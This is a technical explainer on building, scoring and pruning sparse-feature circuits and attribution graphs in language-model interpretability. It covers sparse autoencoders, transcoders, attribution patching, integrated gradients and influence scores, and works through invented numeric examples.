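# Pruning and Pinning Features in a Sparse-Feature Circuit to Find the Concepts Behind a Model's Prediction

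## What a sparse-feature circuit is and why most active features must be set aside

A sparse-feature circuit is a graph that describes how a language model arrived at a particular prediction. Most of its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activations that a training procedure has picked out. Features often match something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "end of a plural noun". The edges show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another feature or the score of a possible next word. These graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by how its parts work.

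Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built sparse-feature circuits for Pythia-70M, a small open model. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic published a different construction in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Later that year Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released free software that builds the same kind of circuit for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has since shifted its effort from decomposing whole models into parts towards present-day safety work.

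The main practical difficulty is that a short prompt can activate thousands of features, most of which contribute little to the model's prediction of the next word.

### From prompt to next token

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It carries one such vector per token position through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, so that what travels up the stack is a running sum, the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

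$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector (its embedding), $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP, short for multilayer perceptron.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights that set how much a position takes from itself and from each earlier position, then uses them to combine linearly transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Both blocks work on a normalized copy of the stream, which is the stream divided by a measure of its size.

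After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. The usual account of this is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features, each either 0 or 1 and each on with probability $p$, are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only one is on, the sign of $h$ shows which. If both are on, they cancel and $h$ is 0, the same as when both are off. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ for one feature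 and the negative part for the other is therefore wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% at $p = 0.01$. A linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

So a network can pack many features into few dimensions as long as few of them are on at once, and getting them back out takes a nonlinearity that suppresses the cross-talk. (Polysemantic neurons can also have a duller cause. Put two features at right angles to each other and rotate the pair by 45 degrees: both neurons now respond to both features, though nothing is crowded.)

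### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary is a small auxiliary network that learns to do this unpacking. It takes an activation vector $h$ from one place in the model and reconstructs a vector $h'$ at the same place or another:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} + e.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ compares $h$ with a large set of learned directions. The function $f$ sets most of the results to zero, leaving only a few nonzero entries in $z$. One common choice of $f$, JumpReLU, zeroes anything below a learned threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, its value is the feature's activation on that token, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction along which the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training pushes the reconstruction towards $h'$ while keeping $z$ sparse. The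 dictionary has far more features than the model's vector has dimensions, often at least 32 times as many, according to Hanna and colleagues.

The last term, $e$, is the error, the part of $h'$ that the features do not reconstruct. It accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained. Researchers keep it in the equation because the real model's later layers receive it, and leaving it out would change what the model computes.

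To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher runs the dictionary over a large body of text and reads the passages where the feature is most active. The tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes or suppresses also help show this.

Three kinds of dictionary matter for circuits. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs its input activations. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so the transcoder's features stand in for the MLP's computation. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also takes in MLP inputs, but each of its features contributes to the MLP output of its own layer and every later layer. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ therefore sums contributions from that layer and all earlier ones.

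Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each passing the signal to the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into features at layer 1. However, cross-layer transcoders take more computation to train, and their causal structure differs from the model's own if the model does pass the signal along step by step.

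### Two families of circuit

Marks and colleagues built their circuits from SAE features. They attached SAEs to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and treated each feature and each error term, at each token position, as a node. They then chose pairs of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number to explain, here the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". A node's score estimates how much that number would change if the node took the value it has on the other input. Nodes and edges that score above a threshold make up the circuit. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

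That comparison is now much less convincing. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work counted the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, but the second matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations together by that point. When they used the activations in the middle of the MLP instead, in the larger model Llama 3.1 8B, circuits shrank by a factor of about 100, and a better scoring method closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's behavior on the same agreement tasks almost perfectly, with no error term. Small size is therefore a weak argument for dictionaries, and readability is a better one. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoder features of both kinds scored well above MLP neurons on automated measures of interpretability, even after the researchers had zeroed the neurons' weaker activations.

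The strength of an edge between two features in an SAE circuit is only an approximation, because the path between them usually runs through an MLP, where the first feature affects a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders to solve this problem in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024). A transcoder replaces the MLP, which removes these nonlinearities from the path between features. Ameisen and colleagues built their method on this idea and called the result an attribution graph.

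### Building an attribution graph

Construction starts from the replacement model, which is the original model with transcoder features in place of its MLPs. Without correction, the replacement model built with the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model matched the original's top next token on half of a set of test prompts. To correct it for a single prompt, the researcher runs the original model on that prompt, measures the reconstruction error at every layer and position, and adds those errors back in as constants. The researcher also fixes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from that run. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt, but the stored errors would be wrong for any other prompt.

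The graph has four types of node:

- features, one node for each active feature at each token position
- the embeddings of the prompt's tokens
- error nodes, one for each stored reconstruction error
- output nodes, for the most likely next tokens (in circuit-tracer, the top ten or as many as cover 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer)

With attention and normalization fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear, and an edge has a simple definition. The edge from source feature $s$ to target $t$ is

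$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The weight adds up every linear route from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, whether the route stays in the residual stream or passes through attention heads to another position. In practice one backward pass from a target yields all of its incoming edges. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that a whole graph takes from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

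Apart from a constant, a target's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. For example, Gemma-2 2B completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late feature promoting "Austin" has four inputs. A Texas feature with activation 4.0 and weight 0.5 contributes 2.0, and a feature for capitals with activation 3.0 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2. The embedding of "Dallas" adds 0.1 and an error node subtracts 0.3, for a total of 3.0. If the target's threshold is 1.5, the target is on, with activation 3.0. Removing the Texas feature lowers the total to 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the target switches off. Its activation falls by 3.0, even though the Texas feature contributed only 2.0 to its input. Edges therefore show how much each source contributed on this run, but they do not always predict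 the effect of an intervention.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. This is a minor problem on most prompts, but on some it ruins the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled-spelling request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

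Fixing the attention patterns also limits the graph, which shows what information moved from one position to another but not why attention moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier token "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, that attention picked that token because "Aunt" came before it.

### The scale of the problem

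Only a tiny fraction of the dictionary's features are active on any one token. In the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token out of 30 million, fewer than one in a hundred thousand. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model averaged 88. But a graph includes the active features at every position, so at 235 per token, a ten-token prompt gives 2,350 feature nodes and about 2.8 million pairs of them. A feature can feed only into later layers, at its own or later positions. This rules out many of those pairs but still allows more than a million edges.

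Other dictionaries give larger counts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs on the layers of Gemma-2 2B and found between 10,700 and 31,100 features with a nonzero score per example. Hanna and Ameisen, who used per-layer transcoders, computed incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory.

A graph of that size is too large for a person to read, and most of its nodes explain little. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behavior the graph explains. Researchers then leave out more features by hand, including some that matter to the output. For example, a feature for "this is a math problem" may be necessary for an addition, but it is just as active on every other addition, so it does not help explain why the answer is 95.

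### Active, influential, meaningful

Deciding which features to set aside requires distinguishing three claims about each one: that it is active on this prompt, that it influences this output, and that it represents a certain concept. Running the dictionary shows whether the feature is active, but the other two claims need separate evidence.

A feature can be active, and even influence later tokens, but be irrelevant to the token in question. Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is", and predicting it doesn't require knowing the capital, so the Austin representation probably doesn't affect that prediction. Being able to decode "Austin" from the activations at that point doesn't show otherwise, since decoding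 methods are known to pick up information that the model never uses.

A feature can influence a circuit's output and still have the wrong label. One feature in Haiku's addition circuit responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues first took it for a feature of sums ending in 5, because such sums followed it in the text examples. They caught the mistake by checking the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, but such a complete check is impossible for a concept like "harmful request". A good label also does not show that the model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. In their survey, they grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can read it" to "the account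 predicts new interventions", and warn that a result at one level does not automatically carry over to another.

The graph also omits inactive features, even though a prediction sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. For example, features for well-known people suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features. The graph won't show these suppressed features unless the researcher already suspects they matter and adds them.

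### Pinning, clamping and the order of work

The word "pinning" has two uses in this field. In the circuit-tracer interface, a researcher pins a node by clicking on it, which keeps it in a separate pane where they can assemble a small subgraph. This changes nothing in the model. Other writers say they pin a feature when they fix its value while the model runs, for example by setting feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at the fourth token. This does change the computation, and "clamping" is the better word for it. Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero or to its average value, and steering it means pushing it well above or below its natural value. Researchers pin the features they find interesting, but they have to clamp a feature to find out whether the model depends on it.

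For the Dallas prompt, a researcher scores every node for its direct and indirect influence on "Austin" and prunes those below a cutoff. The researcher then pins the remaining features that seem to carry the answer and groups those with a shared role into a supernode, so that half a dozen Texas features become a single box labeled "Texas". To test this grouping, the researcher clamps the Texas features and sees whether another answer replaces "Austin". Finally, the researcher checks that the original model responds as the graph predicts, because until then the graph has described only the replacement model.

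## Scoring each feature's effect on the prediction

A feature's score estimates how much the model's output would change if the feature had a different value. To compute it, a researcher must first choose a number to represent the output and a value to compare the feature's activation with. Either choice can move a feature from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

### Which output to explain

The simplest way to score a feature is by its effect on the logit of a single token, such as "Austin" for the prompt about Dallas. However, a feature can score highly this way without changing the model's prediction. The softmax gives token $i$ the probability $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where the $z$ are the logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

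The difference between two logits avoids this, since anything that raises both equally cancels out. (It equals the difference in log-probabilities that Marks and colleagues used for "are" and "is", because both log-probabilities subtract the same normalizing term.) But it measures only how much the model prefers "Austin" to, say, "Sacramento", so the effects of features that make it name a capital at all cancel out too.

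A researcher can measure a feature's effect on the probabilities of all tokens with the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ is the distribution after the feature is changed. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show whether the feature made the answer more or less likely.

For an invented example, suppose that only three tokens are possible, "Austin", "Sacramento" and "the", with logits 5, 2 and 3. The table shows what happens to each measure on removing one of three features:

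| Feature | What it adds | Fall in "Austin" logit | Fall in "Austin" minus "Sacramento" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 to "Austin" | 2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Capitals | 2 to "Austin" and "Sacramento" | 2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| General | 1.5 to every token | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The capitals feature ties for the largest effect on the logit, has no effect on the logit difference, and has a close second-largest effect on the KL divergence. Whether it is relevant therefore depends on which of these quantities we want to explain. In Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer, the default graph has an output node for each likely token, but users can also trace back from any function of the logits, including a difference.

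### What to compare the feature with

Marks and colleagues take their definition of a feature's effect from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let $m$ be the chosen output number, $a$ the feature's activation on the prompt $x$, and $a'$ the baseline, meaning the value to compare it with. The indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')\big) - m(x),$$

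where $\mathrm{do}(a=a')$ means that the researcher sets the activation to $a'$ during the run and lets everything after it respond. If $m$ is the logit of the right answer, a feature that supports the answer has a negative indirect effect.

The name "indirect effect" is confusing because the effect includes the feature's direct edge to the logit as well as its routes through later features. "Indirect" refers to the route from the input through the feature to the output. Hanna and colleagues use a baseline of zero and call the same quantity the total effect.

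The usual baselines are zero, the feature's average over some dataset, and its value on a contrasting prompt. Suppose the capitals feature has activation 4.0 on the Dallas prompt, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the "Austin" logit. With a baseline of zero, its effect is −2.0. With a baseline of 3.6, its average over a set of questions about capitals, the effect is only −0.2. If the contrasting prompt replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland", the activation probably stays at 4.0 and the effect is zero. But if the contrasting prompt asks for the governor of the state containing Dallas, the capitals feature may again have an effect of −2.0, and the Texas features an effect of zero.

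Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline removes whatever the two prompts share, which helps when the shared part is uninteresting. It can also give a nonzero score to a feature that is inactive on the original prompt, which a baseline of zero never does. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin and looking at features active on at least one of the two.

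The drawback is that contrasting prompts have to line up token by token. When Marks and colleagues had only single, unrelated texts, they used zero as the baseline and summed each feature's effects over all positions before averaging over texts.

Whether a component appears to matter can depend on the baseline. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified one-block model. Suppose a decision depends on the sign of a sum, and two components each contribute −½, for a total of −1. Removing either component leaves −½, which doesn't change the decision, so each looks dispensable. If each component contributes +1 on the contrasting input, copying that value into either one gives −½ + 1 = +½. This flips the decision, so each looks sufficient to control it. Both results are correct. The effect of removal depends on the component's contribution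 on this input, while the effect of copying depends on how much that contribution differs between the two inputs, and neither quantity bounds the other.

### Activation size

A feature's activation takes the least compute of any score, since it needs only one forward pass and no knowledge of the output. But it doesn't measure what the model does with the feature, so it is the score most likely to give high values to features that accompany the answer without contributing to it. Its scale is also partly arbitrary. Doubling a feature's activation and halving the length of its decoder direction leaves its contribution to the model unchanged, unless the dictionary fixes the length of its decoder directions.

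*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) compared five ways of choosing features from cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Choosing features by activation size gave the worst match to the original model's output at every budget up to 200 features.

Averaging activations over many inputs doesn't fix this. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the attribution of an ablation into a term based on the feature's mean activation and a covariance, which can have either sign. To see how the covariance can matter, suppose a feature has activation 1 on half of the inputs, where each unit raises the output by 1, and activation 3 on the other half, where each unit lowers the output by 1. The average effect per unit is zero, so multiplying it by the mean activation gives zero, but the feature's average contribution is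 $(1 - 3)/2 = -1$. The same paper shows that a score computed from activations at only some token positions misses the entire effect of ablating the feature at the other positions.

### Direct effect on the logit

A feature's direct effect on the prediction is the weight of its edge to the output node, $a_s w_{s\to t}$. One backward pass computes this effect for every feature, and the result is exact within the local replacement model.

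A feature's direct effect on the prediction doesn't include its influence through other features. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues found that the features for the word "Analytics" contribute mostly by activating features that promote an "A" in the right place, which in turn activate features that promote "DAG". Ranking features by direct effect therefore puts those from the last step of the computation at the top and tends to leave out the earlier ones that explain it.

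### Replacing features one at a time

A researcher can measure the indirect effect exactly by changing one feature, running the model, and recording the output. This takes one forward pass per feature, which Chen and colleagues put at more than 4,000 passes per prompt.

Measuring each feature's effect exactly can still produce a poor ranking. In Gemma-2-2B, an average of 5,190 features were active per prompt, but only about 185 had a nonzero effect when Chen and colleagues replaced them one at a time. In Llama-3.2-1B, about 255 of 4,188 did. Other features often compensate for the replaced one, so thousands of features tie at zero, and the ranking is random beyond the first couple of hundred.

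### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all the indirect effects together. The gradient $\partial m/\partial a$ is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes, and multiplying it by the change in activation gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a).$$

One backward pass produces the gradients for every feature, so the whole ranking takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. With a baseline of zero, it takes only one forward pass and one backward pass.

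Attribution patching extrapolates in a straight line from the current activation, so its estimate is wrong when the true response is curved. Suppose a feature with activation $a = 4$ is the only thing that favors "Austin" over a single rival, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit difference. Setting the feature to zero lowers the logit difference by 4, which attribution patching estimates exactly. But if $m$ is the probability of "Austin", then $m = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which falls from 0.98 to 0.50. The gradient at $a = 4$ is only 0.018, because the probability has almost levelled off there, so attribution patching estimates a fall of 0.07 instead of the true 0.48.

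This is a good reason to prefer logit differences to probabilities. The KL divergence is even worse because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient on the original run is zero for every feature. To use it, a researcher has to take the gradient somewhere else, such as on the contrasting prompt.

A better output measure doesn't correct errors caused by nonlinearities inside the network. Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs and found them accurate for most features and error terms, but too low in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream.

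### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

Marks and colleagues corrected most of these underestimates with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at $N$ points between the baseline and the current activation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}} = (a' - a)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{k}{N}(a - a')}.$$

(Their printed formula omits the $1/N$, which doesn't affect the ranking but does affect any fixed threshold.) With $N = 10$, the value they used, the estimated fall in the "Austin" probability becomes 0.53, much closer to 0.48.

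This method takes a lot of computation because moving an early feature along its path changes the later ones, so features in different layers need separate calculations. Features that don't depend on each other can share one. A model with 20 successive stages would need about 200 gradient calculations at $N = 10$. Marks and colleagues could run this many because their model was small.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for a cheaper correction. Write $\delta = a' - a$ for the change. The error of attribution patching is then

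$$\mathrm{IE} - \widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, which describes how the response bends. Computing the quadratic term doesn't require the full matrix. Two backward passes give the product $H\delta$, and the whole calculation costs about three times as much as a single backward pass.

The same term can show when an estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide the term's size by the size of the original estimate. If the ratio is well below 1, the estimate is probably sound, and if it is around 1 or higher, the error may be as large as the estimate. For the "Austin" probability, the term is −0.14 and the original estimate is −0.07, so the ratio is 1.9. Adding the term gives −0.21, which is closer to the true change but still less than half of it, because a move from 4 to 0 is too large for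 one step. Splitting the move into $K$ steps and correcting each one shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

Earlier corrections were based on the curvature of the component itself, such as a neuron's activation function. According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from the rest of the network. Across three model families, curvature over the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, with almost no correlation between the two ($r = 0.04$), and correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750%. On their hardest setting, the multi-step correction was more accurate than integrated gradients and used less than a third of the computation. They estimate that integrated gradients would take around 25 GPU-days per task on models of 8 billion parameters or more. Their correction should in principle work for dictionary features too, but they did not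 determine how much extra error the dictionary's own nonlinearity adds.

### Features that switch on or off

That nonlinearity is especially difficult because it can include a jump, which derivatives at the starting point don't reveal. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the $k$ features with the largest scores and sets the others to zero. Suppose $k = 2$, three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, and an intervention in an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2. A gradient-based estimate predicts that the second feature falls from 3.0 to 2.8. But the third feature now replaces it in the top two, so the second falls from 3.0 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9.

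Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in five public pairs of TopK autoencoders on small Pythia models, each pair covering one layer and the next. This changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. When it did, the features entering or leaving the selection accounted for 73 to 84% of the summed squared change in activations. In a ReLU autoencoder, whose features rise smoothly from zero, features crossing zero accounted for only 5%. The JumpReLU features in Anthropic's transcoders also jump when they cross their thresholds.

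To correct this, Li adds the predicted change to every feature's score, active or not, and then selects the top $k$ again. On one pair of Pythia-70M autoencoders, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. But when Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model, they gave a less accurate estimate of the effect on subject-verb agreement than the old predictions had. The features that swapped places added up to a larger change than the model itself makes. Part of the problem therefore lies in the dictionary, where one feature can replace another while the underlying activation barely changes.

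Marks and colleagues largely avoid the problem of jumps when they score each feature's effect on the output, because they pass gradients straight through each dictionary as if it returned its input unchanged. Jumps are a greater concern when estimating how one feature changes another, and an attribution graph consists of such estimates.

### Feature Attribution Patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder adds to the outputs of many layers, so its score has to combine its effects at all of them. Chen and colleagues do this with Feature Attribution Patching (FAP). For feature $f$ at token position $t$, the score is

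$$S_{\mathrm{FAP}}(f,t) = \sum_s \big(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\big)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s(t)} m.$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the feature's activation on the original prompt minus its activation on a contrasting one, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the direction the feature writes at place $s$ in the model, and $\nabla_{h_s(t)} m$ is the gradient of the output number $m$ with respect to the model's activation at that place. Suppose the feature's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the contrasting one, and the feature writes to two places. If each unit of activation raises $m$ by 0.4 through the first place and lowers it by 0.1 through the second, the score is $2 \times (0.4 - 0.1) = 0.6$.

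This is attribution patching with the sum over layers written out and the sign reversed, so a positive score means that the feature supports the original output. Like attribution patching, it needs only one forward and backward pass by Chen and colleagues' count. It also ranks the many moderately important features that all score zero when replaced one at a time.

The scoring method also has the same weakness as attribution patching, because it scores each feature as if the others stayed unchanged. Chen and colleagues define the synergy of two features as their combined effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For example, two features that each recover 0.1 of the model's performance alone and 0.5 together have a synergy of 0.3. If each recovered 0.4 alone and the combined effect were still 0.5, the synergy would be −0.3, which suggests that the features do the same job.

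In Llama-3.2-1B, a feature for tokens starting with "J" fell just short of the cutoff under FAP. It had a synergy of about +0.16 with a later feature for given names and about −0.38 with a feature for "Jacob". A variant called FAP-Synergy recovers such features. It tests each feature near the cutoff with eight features ranked safely above it, and raises the feature's score if the typical synergy is positive. Negative synergies don't lower the score. The extra tests help mainly when the budget is 100 features or fewer.

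### Influence in an attribution graph

An attribution graph already contains the direct effects between nodes, so a researcher can score a feature by following its paths to the output. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the feature's influence, and compute it as follows:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$.
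3. Add up the paths of every length. The entries of $A$ cover paths of one step, those of $A^2$ cover paths of two steps, and so on, and a path's strength is the product of the shares along it. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

4. Average the rows of $B$ that belong to output nodes, weighting each by the probability of its token.

The sum in the third step always ends, because edges only run forward and no path can return to where it started. (The published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the column of token probabilities. With targets as rows, that would give every node a score of zero, so the probabilities have to multiply $B$ from the left.)

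Take an invented graph with one output logit, three features, an input token and an error node:

- The logit receives 3 from f1 and 1 from f2.
- f1 receives 2 from f3 and 2 from the token.
- f2 receives −1 from f3 and 3 from the error node.
- f3 receives all its input from the token.

After the second step, f1 supplies 0.75 of the logit's input and f2 supplies 0.25. Feature f3 supplies half of f1's input and a quarter of f2's, so its influence is $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.4375$. The table separates each influence by path length.

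| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.8125 |
| f1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| f3 | 0 | 0.4375 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| f2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |

f3 has no direct edge to the logit, but it outranks f2, which has one. The influences add up to more than 1 because each path counts towards every node on it. The influences of the token and the error node add up to exactly 1 because every path starts at one of them.

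However, the absolute values hide that f3 inhibits f2. If the features have no constant terms and stay above their thresholds, setting f3 to zero halves the input to f1, whose contribution to the logit falls from 3 to 1.5. It also raises the input to f2 from 2 to 3, so the contribution of f2 rises from 1 to 1.5. The logit therefore falls from 4 to 3, the same drop as when f2 is removed instead. The two features have equal effects, yet the influence of f3 is 75% higher because the calculation adds the absolute values of its effects along two routes, which partly cancel.

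Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In this graph, that lowers the influence of f3 to 0.375 and raises that of the error node to 0.25, but it also leaves inhibition out of the calculation entirely. A later paper, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), defines influence as a signed contribution to the logit and takes absolute values only to rank the features. By that definition, f2 and f3 would tie. Papers therefore use "influence" for different quantities.

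Influence also uses no contrasting prompt, so features common to every addition problem can still rank highly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which studies edits to the facts stored in a model, builds two graphs and scores nodes by what changed between them. One of its scores takes the change in a node's influence, subtracts the median change over all nodes, and divides by the typical deviation from that median. Another measures how much a node's connections have shifted from some neighbors to others.

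Building the graph takes most of the computation needed to calculate influence. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output nodes and repeatedly compute the incoming edges of whichever nodes have the most influence so far. They therefore never run a backward pass for the least influential features.

### Testing influence against ablations

Ameisen and colleagues tested on 20 prompts whether influence predicts the effect of intervening on a feature. They ablated every feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the ablation. They then correlated the logarithm of this divergence with the logarithm of each score. Influence was the best predictor, followed by the direct edge to the logit, and activation size was the worst.

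They also tested whether the entries of $B$ predict the influence between pairs of features. For each pair, they ablated the earlier feature and measured the size of the change in the later one, relative to its original activation. The Spearman rank correlation between the entries and these changes averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts. Few pairs had a large entry but no measured effect, or a small entry but a large effect.

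This is reasonable support for using influence to decide which features to look at first, but weaker evidence that the graph describes the model correctly. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during the ablations, as they do when building the graph, so the tests could not detect effects that work by redirecting attention. With attention fixed, an ablation is also almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because both depend on the same fixed weights. Only effects that pass through intermediate features really test the graph, and the correlation of 0.72 combines these with direct effects. Both tests also compared sizes and ignored signs, so they could not show that influence is wrong about f3.

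## Pruning the graph and measuring what is lost

Once every node has a score, a researcher decides how many to keep. A larger graph preserves more of the model's computation, but a person can read only a small one. Pruning removes the lowest-scoring nodes and edges, and several measures estimate how much of the prediction the rest account for.

### Pruning nodes, then edges

Ameisen and colleagues prune in two stages. They begin with the nodes:

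1. Compute each node's influence on the output.
2. Sort the nodes from most to least influential.
3. Go down the list keeping a running total of influence, as a share of the sum over all nodes.
4. Keep the nodes for which this running total is at most 0.8.

They then prune the edges between the remaining nodes:

1. Rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1 again, and recompute the influences.
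2. Score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. Output nodes have no influence of their own, so the probability of the token takes its place.
3. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they make up 0.98 of the total score.

The researchers chose both thresholds by hand and describe the choice as arbitrary. They wanted graphs small enough to interpret that still contained the important paths. With these settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Most of the reduction in edges comes from the first stage, which prunes nodes, because removing a node also removes every edge connected to it. If edges were spread evenly, removing 90% of the nodes would remove 99% of the edges.

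In the invented five-node graph used above to calculate influence, the token has an influence of 0.8125, f1 has 0.75, f3 has 0.4375, f2 has 0.25 and the error node has 0.1875. These add up to 2.4375, and the running totals as fractions of that sum are 0.33, 0.64, 0.82, 0.92 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only the token and f1, because adding f3 would bring the total to 0.82. A threshold of 0.9 adds f3, and 0.95 adds f2.

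Current software applies the threshold slightly differently. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, documents its rule in *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. A threshold of 0.8 keeps the fewest nodes whose total reaches 0.8, so it would keep f3. One extra node hardly matters in a graph of several hundred.

Rescaling the edges can make a pruned graph look more complete than it is. Pruning at a threshold of 0.95 removes the error node from the example, although that node supplied three quarters of the input to f2. This leaves f3 as the only source, and rescaling raises its share from 0.25 to 1. A researcher therefore has to compare the pruned graph with the original to find out what pruning has lost.

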